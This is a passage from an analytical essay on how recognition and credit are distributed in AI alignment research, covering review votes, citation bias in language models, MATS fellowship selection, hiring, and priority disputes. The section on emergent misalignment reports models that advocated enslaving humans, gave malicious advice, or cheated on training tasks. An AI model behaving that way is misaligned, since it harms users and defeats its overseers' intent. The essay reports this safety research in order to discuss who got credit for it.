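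In the 2022 review, 89 percent of the posts received no votes in the first round. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that 579 of the 5,330 posts received at least one vote in that round, 363 received at least two, and 168 received a written review and reached the final vote. According to van de Rijt, a crowd can correct its early mistakes only if people see the options they neglected, and there is little sign that anyone took a second look at most of the posts without votes.

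The posts with the most votes in the first round were familiar ones. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) lists "AGI Ruin" first, followed by "Death With Dignity", "Simulators", Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, and "Reward is not the optimization target". Four of these five were also among the six most-linked posts. People can only vote for posts they remember, though these may also have been the best posts of the year.

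Established users also cast more votes on average. Those with at least 1,000 karma made up 36 percent of the voters and cast 56 percent of the votes. The 24 people with at least 10,000 karma made up 7 percent of the voters and cast 16 percent of the votes. Established users may have read more of the posts, which would be a good reason to vote more. But the review cannot serve as an independent check on karma, because many of the same people decide both.

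Raemon made the links ranking partly to help reviewers find "hidden gems". It can help them find posts like Hubinger's, which had modest karma but proved useful to other writers, though it cannot help with a post that hardly anyone read when it came out.

### Papers shared on X

Machine-learning researchers also rely on a few people who post links to new papers on X. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two widely followed accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. The study matched about 7,200 shared papers with papers that neither account had shared. The papers in each pair came from the same year and the same conference or journal, covered similar topics, and had authors with similar citation records.

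Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. Papers that Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their matches. The accounts shared half of the papers within a day of release and 95 percent within a week, so they were not simply picking papers that had already become popular.

The people who shared these papers may have been good at picking ones that were about to become popular. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared peer-review scores for the 939 pairs that had them, and found no significant difference. They then used the scores to adjust for hidden differences in quality. Before the adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjusted effects were smaller but still above zero.

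Review scores are a weak guide to how much other researchers will use a paper. Reviewers might give the same score to a careful study of a minor question and to a new model that hundreds of people will build on, and an experienced curator would know which one to share. Randomly assigning which papers get shared would solve this problem. Weissburg and colleagues cite two randomised trials in other fields that found no significant effect of tweets on citations, but those trials may have involved much smaller audiences, and researchers in those fields use X less. The effect in machine learning is probably real, but the medians are likely to overstate it.

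Because the study compares authors with similar citation records, it can estimate how much a share helps a paper, but not whether famous authors get more shares. The eight authors on the two accounts' most-shared lists are all prominent, and five worked at Microsoft or Google. But they also published a great many papers, so they could have topped the lists without favouritism. The study covers machine learning in general and has no separate figures for alignment.

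### What language models cite

Researchers increasingly ask language models what to read and cite. A famous paper may appear thousands of times in a model's training text and an obscure one hardly at all, so the model should recall the famous one more easily.

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from passages in machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. They then asked GPT-4 to suggest the missing references without searching. Its suggestions resembled the human authors' choices but leaned more heavily towards highly cited work, even after adjusting for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same bias.

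In a larger experiment across all the sciences and humanities, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the details and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had, about 275,000 in all (*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*). They could match only 43 percent of the suggestions to existing works. Of those, about 90 percent were among the most-cited tenth of papers for their field and year, and over 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, more than twice the share among the papers' actual references.

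The invented references could have distorted this comparison. If the model gets famous papers right and makes mistakes on obscure ones, the suggestions that turn out to be real will be unusually famous. The researchers therefore compared the real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most-cited human references, and the model's choices still had more citations.

Newer models still favour highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found that the real papers they cited had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model. A typical paper in the same fields had 50 to 100. Human authors also cite better-known papers than average, so this gap exaggerates the models' bias. But the two models with the highest medians were versions of GPT-5, and the two that invented the most references had the lowest medians, so better accuracy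 did not come with more attention to obscure work, at least among these models.

If researchers accept a model's suggestions, papers that are already highly cited will get more of the new citations, and their lead could grow faster. The labs have many such papers, but the bias favours highly cited papers regardless of who wrote them. A model without a search tool may behave differently from one that searches a database first.

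In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts, replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model received 30 randomly chosen papers from the collection and could cite at most ten.

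The models still kept choosing the same papers. The 12 most-cited papers received between 23 and 30 percent of each model's citations, whereas random choice would have given them about 16 percent. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers were never cited, although each had appeared about 30 times. Models from different companies most often cited nearly the same papers, so mixing models would only partly solve the problem. The best mixture still had 55 percent of the excess concentration.

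Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices were about as evenly spread as random ones. This comparison is limited because one person did most of the work and the experts completed fewer than half of the prompts. When the models had no limit on citations, they cited most of the papers they saw and the concentration disappeared.

The models saw neither names nor citation counts, so fame cannot have influenced them through either. They may still have recognised some of the papers from their titles and abstracts, or learned what a frequently cited paper tends to sound like. An unknown author who writes in that style could benefit, but one with equally good work in a different style could lose out with every model. Human readers with varied tastes would have given that paper more chances.

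None of these experiments tested whether models prefer papers from the labs, including the labs that built them. The nearest evidence is a study by von Wedel and colleagues, described in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), which found that bias towards prestigious institutions persisted or grew modestly when language models assisted with peer review. Researchers could test for a preference in citation by giving models the same alignment abstract with Anthropic's name on some copies and a little-known university's on others.

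## Does recognition decide who is hired into alignment research?

Recognition helps people get hired, but many succeed with little of it. At MATS, the field's main fellowship, about three-quarters of the applicants mentors wanted in 2026 had no reference from an AI safety organisation.

A newcomer typically starts with a fellowship, works under an established researcher, publishes a paper, and then uses the mentor's reference to get a job. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they look for. They relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, which they considered better evidence than publications, credentials or interviews. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

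The interviewees cited a shortage of senior researchers as the reason. An organisation with little time to supervise newcomers wants people who need little supervision, and a bad hire does it a lot of harm.

Someone who has watched a candidate work for three months knows things that a paper doesn't show, so relying on references is not necessarily a Matthew effect. But the candidate first needs the chance to work with someone whose opinion counts, and few such people exist. If only one of two equally good researchers gets that chance, that researcher's advantage can accumulate even when every reference is accurate.

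### How MATS chose its fellows

MATS pairs each fellow with a mentor for about three months. In its announcement for summer 2026, it offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget and mentors from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The fellowship also covers policy and security, so its figures apply to AI safety broadly, not just alignment.

Thirty-one short reports dated May 2026 analyse MATS's selection process (MATS, 2026). They name no author, but they are almost certainly MATS's own work, because they draw on confidential applications and mentors' ratings and mention a labelling step done by "Sanyu". MATS's staff page lists a Sanyu who runs the application process. Some of the reports' written conclusions contradict their tables, so it is safer to rely on the tables.

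The numbers at each stage come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one mentor ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model removed clearly unqualified applicants and then scored the rest. In the largest track, for empirical research, research skills made up half of the score. The model reduced that half by 15 percent for applicants with experience in a neighbouring area and by 40 percent for those with experience in a distant one, so a brilliant researcher from a distant field could lose a fifth of the maximum score. This rule favours people who have already found a way into the field, though relevant experience may well make people better fellows.

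The referees' employers did not count towards this score, but mentors could read the references when choosing applicants. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 percent of those without one. No other type of referee made as much difference.

Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, those ranked by at least one mentor were still about 14 percentage points more likely to have an AI safety referee than those ranked by none. (This follows from the reported AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy, which was 0.568, where 0.5 is guessing.) The difference was about 16 points in the full pool, so the earlier screening does not explain most of it. The comparison does not adjust for skill, and better applicants may have been more likely to have such referees.

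Knowing a particular mentor can also matter. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at 23 applicants who had trained with Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher. Fourteen of them failed the central screen, but mentors ranked eight of those anyway. Mentors ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed the screen and had no special route forward. Nanda's separate selection process may account for the difference, and Nanda may have seen abilities that the screen missed. Some applicants could get around the screen, but the figures don't establish whether they were better than those who couldn't.

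### Do references predict how fellows perform?

References probably contain useful information if they predict both selection and performance. If they predict only selection, reviewers may be responding to the referee's standing. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tested this on 86 fellows from the previous cohort, because the summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet. Mentors had scored the fellows out of ten on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

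| Referee's employer | Ranked by a mentor in 2026, with and without such a referee | Average rating in the previous cohort, with and without | Rated fellows with such a referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% and 7.2% | 7.65 and 7.31 | 32 |
| University, AI | 11.3% and 7.1% | 7.18 and 7.67 | 40 |
| AI industry | 10.2% and 8.3% | 7.19 and 7.52 | 21 |
| University, other science | 9.7% and 8.3% | 7.90 and 7.38 | 9 |

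Fellows with an AI safety referee scored about a third of a point higher than those without one, which could easily be luck. In a typical cohort, 25 to 35 percent of fellows score eight or more, and if the scores follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten to one time in three.

MATS also checked whether the referee's employer helped explain mentors' ratings of fellows beyond what its reviewers' own scores explained. In a sample of 59 fellows, the reviewers' scores explained 18.3 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, and adding whether the fellow had an AI safety referee did not change that figure.

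References from AI safety organisations therefore predict selection much better than performance. Reviewers might be rewarding status, but references could also be a useful signal that is hidden because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted. Suppose reviewers combine an applicant's test results with a referee's report and admit everyone above a certain total. Applicants with a good report can then get in with weaker test results than those without one. The two groups may perform equally well as fellows, even if the reports were a good guide to ability among all applicants.

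Scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, show the same pattern. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the scores predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but their correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. A coding score doesn't depend on a referee's reputation, so a signal can predict selection but not performance even when there is no status effect.

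The ratings provide some evidence against a large status effect. If reviewers had given applicants a large undeserved advantage for knowing the right people, some weak applicants would have got in, and fellows with AI safety referees should have tended to score lower than the others. In fact, they scored slightly higher. This is not conclusive, because strong applicants may be more likely to have such referees, and their scores could keep the average high despite a few weak admissions.

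By the same reasoning, references from academic AI researchers look more doubtful. They were associated with a higher chance of selection but a rating about half a point lower. However, this is one of several comparisons between small groups, and the selection figures and ratings come from different cohorts.

The ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. Mentors rated people they had chosen themselves, and two of the four scores, for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, may favour people already in the field. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 69 percent of the variation in that cohort's scores. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, where a good overall impression raises every score, though good researchers may simply be good at several things.

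The most likely explanation is that references contain information, but reviewers can get most of it from the rest of the application. A small status effect is still possible. MATS recommends showing mentors more prominently whether an applicant has an AI safety referee. Mentors would learn from that label where the referee works, but not what the referee wrote. If the label adds nothing to the existing scores, emphasising it would mainly help applicants who already have connections.

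Selection would involve a lot of luck even without any favouritism. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the measured application features together explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. These figures are probably too high, because MATS tested its models on the same small groups it had used to build them. Some of the 63 people on the 2026 waiting list would probably have done as well as some of the 126 who got offers. But those who accepted offers gained a mentor who could recommend them for their next job.

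### What former fellows say helped them

In a 2025 survey by MATS, 123 former fellows answered questions about their careers and what they had gained from the programme:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

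Skills were the most common single answer, although MATS wrote in its summary that respondents mentioned them less often than connections and credentials. The summary would be more accurate if it had grouped the résumé, connections and references, which received 75 mentions in total. But respondents could choose more than one answer, so fewer than 75 people made these mentions.

An earlier MATS survey, from 2024, had a similar result. It covered 72 former fellows, or 46 percent of those from the first four programmes. When MATS asked how the fellowship had helped them in job applications, 49 percent mentioned better skills and 38 percent mentioned credentials that employers could easily recognise.

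Both surveys were voluntary, and people with successful careers may have been more willing to reply. Former fellows also can't easily tell why an employer chose them. Someone may credit new skills when the mentor's name got them hired, or the reverse. The answers are consistent with a fellowship that improves people's work and also makes them better known.

The 2025 survey's figures on employers are probably wrong. Its table implies that 86 of 106 respondents worked at a frontier lab, including all 18 from the latest cohort, but it also lists nearly all of them as working at AI safety organisations. MATS's review of the programme's spring 2024 extension found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded, although most were aiming for one. The high figures more likely reflect a mislabelled column than an increase in hiring since then.

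Estimates of the field's size also make the figures hard to believe. In September 2025, one count put about 620 full-time staff at organisations doing technical AI safety work. Dividing its list by type of employer gives roughly these totals:

| Employer | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 85 | 14% |
| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| Government bodies | 50 | 8% |
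| Nonprofits, start-ups and other companies | 355 | 57% |

The count relied on estimates from organisations' websites, listed one nonprofit twice and left out many academics who work on safety without calling it that. The labs may also have hired many more people since. Even so, if 86 respondents worked at frontier labs, they alone would have matched the estimated safety staff of the three main labs. Lab safety jobs are scarce compared with the supply of trained people, since MATS made 126 offers for a single summer. Many good researchers will miss out on a lab job, like the occupants of Merton's "forty-first chair".

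### Do companies hire people who are already recognised?

The evidence on whether recognition decides who is hired is better for AI researchers in general than for alignment researchers. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move from universities to companies.

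In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite that study's finding that researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The figure is a statistical model's estimate, and because it compares people who differ in both seniority and citations, it doesn't show how much the citations mattered.

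Age by itself makes a considerable difference to who leaves academia for industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. By 2021, about 6.6 percent of academics under 40 were leaving for industry each year, compared with about 3.4 percent of academics of all ages. The share of all AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

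Researchers also have strong reasons to accept these jobs. Between 2001 and 2021, the inflation-adjusted annual earnings needed to be among the top 1 percent of earners in AI research rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. When highly cited people move into companies, the move therefore reflects what researchers want as well as whom companies choose. Highly cited researchers may also be better at research, so companies could be hiring them for their ability rather than for their recognition.

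In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to separate recognition from ability. ICLR publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Its editors accepted more than 80 percent of papers with an average score above 6.5 out of ten and rejected most of those below 5, but papers in between could go either way. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a second committee rejected 60 percent of the papers the first had accepted.

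Miserocchi and colleagues followed about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in reviewers' scores, background, publications and earlier jobs. They then tracked which authors moved to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft.

Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of these companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. It was about 2 points for authors who already had academic jobs. This fits what Azoulay and colleagues found in citations, where an honour most helped scientists who were not yet well known.

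Even after the adjustment, accepted papers had an average review score 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale, so they may have been slightly better. Accepted authors also had a reason to attend the conference, where they could meet recruiters. But these meetings probably explain only a small part of the result, because acceptance raised students' and postdocs' employment at the conference's smaller sponsors by only about 1 percentage point within a year.

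Among students and postdocs, acceptance gave men a lasting advantage in getting jobs at the six companies but did not help them get permanent-track university posts. Women gained no lasting advantage at the companies, but saw a 7-point increase in university posts one to two years later.

This is good evidence that a publication can change who gets hired, even when a rejected paper was about as good. It is weaker evidence about alignment jobs, because the six companies include Google DeepMind (through Alphabet) but not Anthropic or OpenAI, and the study has no separate results for safety teams. Those teams may care less about conference papers, since the people Teichman interviewed strongly preferred trusted references.

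### Does a job at a lab bring more recognition?

The evidence is mixed on whether the job itself makes a researcher better known. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that industry researchers received on average twice as many citations as academics, while publishing less. But companies recruit people who are already influential, and in that study, the academic impact of researchers who moved to industry gradually declined. The 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues also found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved.

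Academics who move to industry publish much less afterward. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with academics who changed universities. Three years after moving, those in industry were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year relative to the others. They were also producing several times as many patents, and their relative earnings had risen by 63 percent.

Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the six large companies with those who took permanent-track university posts. After five years, the company researchers' annual output had fallen by about 57 percent relative to the academics, and their output of AI papers by about 46 percent. They were also about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that other researchers cited. Yet they became relatively more likely to publish an AI paper in the most-cited tenth. This resembles the citation gap between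 companies and universities, where the companies' advantage came mainly from a few highly cited papers.

The new employer may not have caused all of the fall in output. Before they moved, the researchers who joined large companies had been increasing their output faster than the others. If they were working unusually hard to attract an offer, they might have slowed down anyway. Alignment teams may also be freer to publish than the rest of a company, because a lab has less reason to keep a safety method secret than a way to improve its products.

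Even the rise in highly cited papers may not be due to the company's name, since researchers who move also get new colleagues and different projects. Citations to papers from before the move would be better evidence of the name's effect, as they were in Azoulay and colleagues' study.

A lab job can also increase a researcher's influence without bringing more citations. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mentor at MATS, where they help choose the fellows. They can then write the kind of reference that employers in the field trust most. In the 2024 survey of former fellows, 54 percent had found a mentor or adviser through the programme and 63 percent had met a research collaborator. A fellow who gets a job this way may later become a mentor, and the fellows they choose will start with the same advantage.

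## Who gets the credit when a lab and outsiders find the same thing?

In the best-known cases, outsiders have mostly kept formal credit for their findings, but a lab's version has sometimes drawn more attention. Merton's comparison of multiple discoveries relied on the findings being about equal, and few cases in alignment fit that well. The researchers have often read each other's drafts, and the later paper usually adds something, such as a test on a larger model.

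A fair comparison of citation counts would need to take them all from one database on the same day, and nobody seems to have published one for these cases. There is better evidence on who published when, what each group added and whom later authors acknowledged.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons.

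A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network meant to undo this. Researchers record a model's internal activity and train the autoencoder to reconstruct it from a longer list of features. The training penalises reconstruction errors and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active at a time. If the method works, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal terms or apostrophes.

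Three groups applied the method to language models within ten months: Conjecture, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*; Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023); and Bricken and colleagues.

| Report | Date | Authors' affiliations | What they studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | December 2022 | Conjecture | Artificial data and a small six-layer language model |
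| Cunningham and colleagues | 15 September 2023 | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | Mainly two language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters |
| Bricken and colleagues | 4 October 2023 | Anthropic | A one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the layer studied |

Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun wrote the Conjecture report. They built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check whether the autoencoder found those features, and it did. Their results on a real language model were harder to interpret. They published early so that others could build on the work, and in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* they explained that they had not had much time for it since.

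Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, continued this work. Their features were easier to interpret than individual neurons or the output of older statistical methods, but the advantage almost disappeared by the model's final layer.

The Anthropic paper came out 19 days later. Bricken and colleagues studied a simpler model, but in much more depth. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the model's activity, while Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million in one of their main experiments. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made the features clearer, so their greater resources were a real advantage. They also published a visual guide to the features, along with a comment from Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher, who had replicated the core results and released a tutorial. Someone who wanted to try the method had good reasons to start with the Anthropic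 paper, regardless of their opinion of the company.

The groups did not work independently. Trenton Bricken, later a lead author at Anthropic, had commented on the Conjecture report and, according to *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, also replicated its result. Conjecture's researchers had themselves started from Anthropic's work on superposition, which had already suggested dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

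Anthropic's researchers acknowledged the outsiders generously, writing that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", which Anthropic had been exploring as one option among several. They described the work of Cunningham and colleagues as a parallel investigation. But these acknowledgements appear deep in a very long paper, and the opening of Anthropic's web summary, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), mentions only earlier efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics.

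Specialists have often cited the outsiders too. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites all three reports together when it introduces the method. In one case the outsiders got too much credit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Cunningham and colleagues alongside a later Anthropic paper for extracting features from models with billions of parameters, but Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied much smaller models.

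Anthropic seems to have received more of the attention. In *Mechanistic?*, a paper that criticises other researchers for overlooking earlier work, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that the results of Bricken and colleagues inspired a flurry of further work, and they list 11 papers as examples. One of the 11 is by Braun, Sharkey and two others. Braun and Sharkey had already written the Conjecture report with a third researcher, but here they appear as followers of Anthropic. Anthropic's results may well have encouraged them to continue, but a reader of that passage would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's work came first.

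Sharkey still became well known, and was the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long survey of the field's unsolved problems. The co-authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and nonprofits, and included Joshua Batson, one of the main contributors to the Anthropic paper.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An AI system in an unfamiliar situation may stop doing anything sensible, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but headed for the end of the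 level.

The team posted a version of the paper in 2021 and presented it at the ICML conference in July 2022. They described their experiments as the first explicit demonstrations of the problem. On 4 October 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind posted *Goal Misgeneralization*. They emphasised that the problem can arise even when designers have specified the goal correctly, and gave examples from several kinds of system, including a language model.

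The earlier team has clear priority for the experiments, and the DeepMind researchers used a term that was already in the title of the ICML paper. But the DeepMind paper extended the idea to other systems instead of repeating the result. If one of these papers had far more citations, the difference could reflect what it covered.

The earlier team is also hard to classify as outsiders. Lauro Langosco belonged to a machine-learning group at Cambridge, but the team's conference slides also list Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher, as an author. The paper's page in the published proceedings omits Orseau, so the person who lost credit worked at the lab. Someone counting affiliations from that page would miss DeepMind's involvement.

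### Learning from human preferences

Academics were training AI systems on human judgements for about a decade before the labs published their best-known paper on the subject. At the University of Texas, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had people train an agent by signalling approval or disapproval. In France, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had people compare a system's behaviours and used the answers to infer what the system should aim for.

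In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains to do whatever the network rates highly. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

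Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues. Their contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks on harder tasks, including Atari games, while asking people for feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agent did. OpenAI later applied the approach to language models in its heavily cited InstructGPT paper.

Each of these papers made the method useful to more people, so the later ones would probably have more citations even if nobody knew who had written them. The lab researchers had also read and cited the earlier work, so they did not find the idea independently. For both reasons, this case is a poor test of the Matthew effect, but it does show how earlier researchers can lose credit without anyone behaving badly. A student who learns the method from InstructGPT will probably cite InstructGPT. Akrour and colleagues'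 work is two steps further back, and most readers do not follow reference lists that far.

### Emergent misalignment

Outsiders can also keep the credit for a discovery when labs follow up on it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code, advocating the enslavement of humans in some answers and giving malicious advice in others.

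In their conference slides, Betley and colleagues call this "a coincidental discovery" that came out of an earlier project on whether models are aware of what they have learned. They worked at the nonprofit Truthful AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the UK AI Security Institute, and universities in London, Warsaw, Toronto and Berkeley, and none listed an AI lab as an affiliation.

The work quickly gained recognition, with the blog *AI Safety at the Frontier* naming it paper of the month for February 2025. In July, Betley and colleagues gave a talk on it at ICML, which offers talks to only a small share of accepted papers. Later that year, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of the *Shallow review*, called it a new agenda that had "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". MATS, where Daniel Tan was a fellow, lists 127 citations for the paper by Betley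 and colleagues, but the count is undated, so it can't be compared with those for the labs' papers.

The labs kept the outsiders' name for the finding when they studied it themselves. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after the harmful training. They found a "toxic persona" feature that predicted whether a model would misbehave, and they could restore good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks.

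The labs had a resource advantage in explaining why this happens. Outsiders could pay to fine-tune GPT-4o, but only OpenAI could examine its internal activity. Betley and colleagues still got credit for the original finding, perhaps because it was surprising, easy to describe and reproducible on models that anyone can download.

This case would be a stronger counterexample to the Matthew effect if a lab had published the same result at about the same time and the outsiders had still received equal recognition. The outsiders also weren't all unknown, since Owain Evans, who led the project, already had a reputation in the field for earlier work on whether language models give truthful answers.

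### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The four cases point in different directions, and counting them would not show how often labs receive credit that outsiders deserve, since the list includes only cases people remember. If a lab's paper had completely eclipsed an outsider's, few people would know about the outsider, and nobody would suggest the case. Famous examples are therefore likely to understate the problem. But people who feel that a lab has taken their credit have a reason to publicise it, which could make such cases seem more common than they are.

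The cases also overlap. Sharkey was an author of the Conjecture report, the paper by Cunningham and colleagues and the CoinRun paper, so one researcher's contacts and reputation affected two of the four. Even four cases chosen at random would be weak evidence. If a lab and an outsider were equally likely to get more of the credit, the lab would get more in all four cases one time in sixteen.

### Did mechanistic interpretability rediscover older work?

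A broader dispute concerns credit for an entire research area, mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this area study the internal parts of neural networks to work out how the networks compute their answers, using tools such as sparse autoencoders. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Olah wanted to distinguish this research from methods that highlight which pixels of an image influenced a model's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the mechanistic approach was new and important in computer vision.

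In 2021 Olah's group turned to language models, which researchers in natural language processing had been studying in similar ways for years. These researchers had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, and their main conference had given it a separate track in 2020. Several of them complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. One of these tools was probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to check whether a model's internal activity contains particular information, such as a word's grammatical role. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the field had also been interested in sparse coding since at least 2018.

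Their clearest example of misplaced credit is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity recorded from a different input, then checks how the output changes. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited the technique to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, but Jesse Vig, Atticus Geiger and their respective colleagues had applied it to neural networks in 2020. At least one paper from the newer community, by Cunningham and colleagues in 2023, did cite Vig for the technique.

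Popular tutorials helped spread a shortened history. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the tutorials' reading lists often began with work from 2021 or 2022, around the time of Anthropic's first papers on language models. A newcomer relying on such a list would naturally treat those papers as the start of the subject. This could produce a Matthew effect even if the newcomer had no particular respect for Anthropic.

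The neglect was mutual. Until mid-2023, most people in mechanistic interpretability shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many academics did not know it existed. Much of it remains hard to find through academic databases. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23 publications from 2024, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence".

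Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the label "mechanistic" came to describe a social group more than a method. In his guide, for instance, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper by Meng and colleagues, which he credited with the technique. The label also attracted grants and students, so academics who had long done similar research began to use it too. If they are right, recognition depended partly on the label, and researchers could gain some by adopting it.

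Defenders of the newer work can reply that some of it was original. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say that Anthropic's research on induction heads, the parts of a model that help it continue a repeated pattern, went beyond earlier efforts. It explained how pairs of components work together instead of describing each one separately. They also credit the movement with making interpretability popular, which may have brought new readers to the older papers.

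Bricken and colleagues cited earlier uses of sparse coding and sparse autoencoders on word representations, as well as a 2021 study by Zeyu Yun and colleagues that applied dictionary learning to a language model. Yun and colleagues had looked for fewer features than the model has dimensions, and Bricken and colleagues argued that looking for more is a very different and harder problem. This is a fair defence of the Anthropic paper, but it does not answer the complaint about tutorials and guides that leave out the older work.

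More recent accounts give the older work more space. In a November 2026 survey, Barez, Saphra and colleagues treat research from the 1980s and 1990s as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, and they say that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work on sparse coding. Many people will have learned the shorter history before then.

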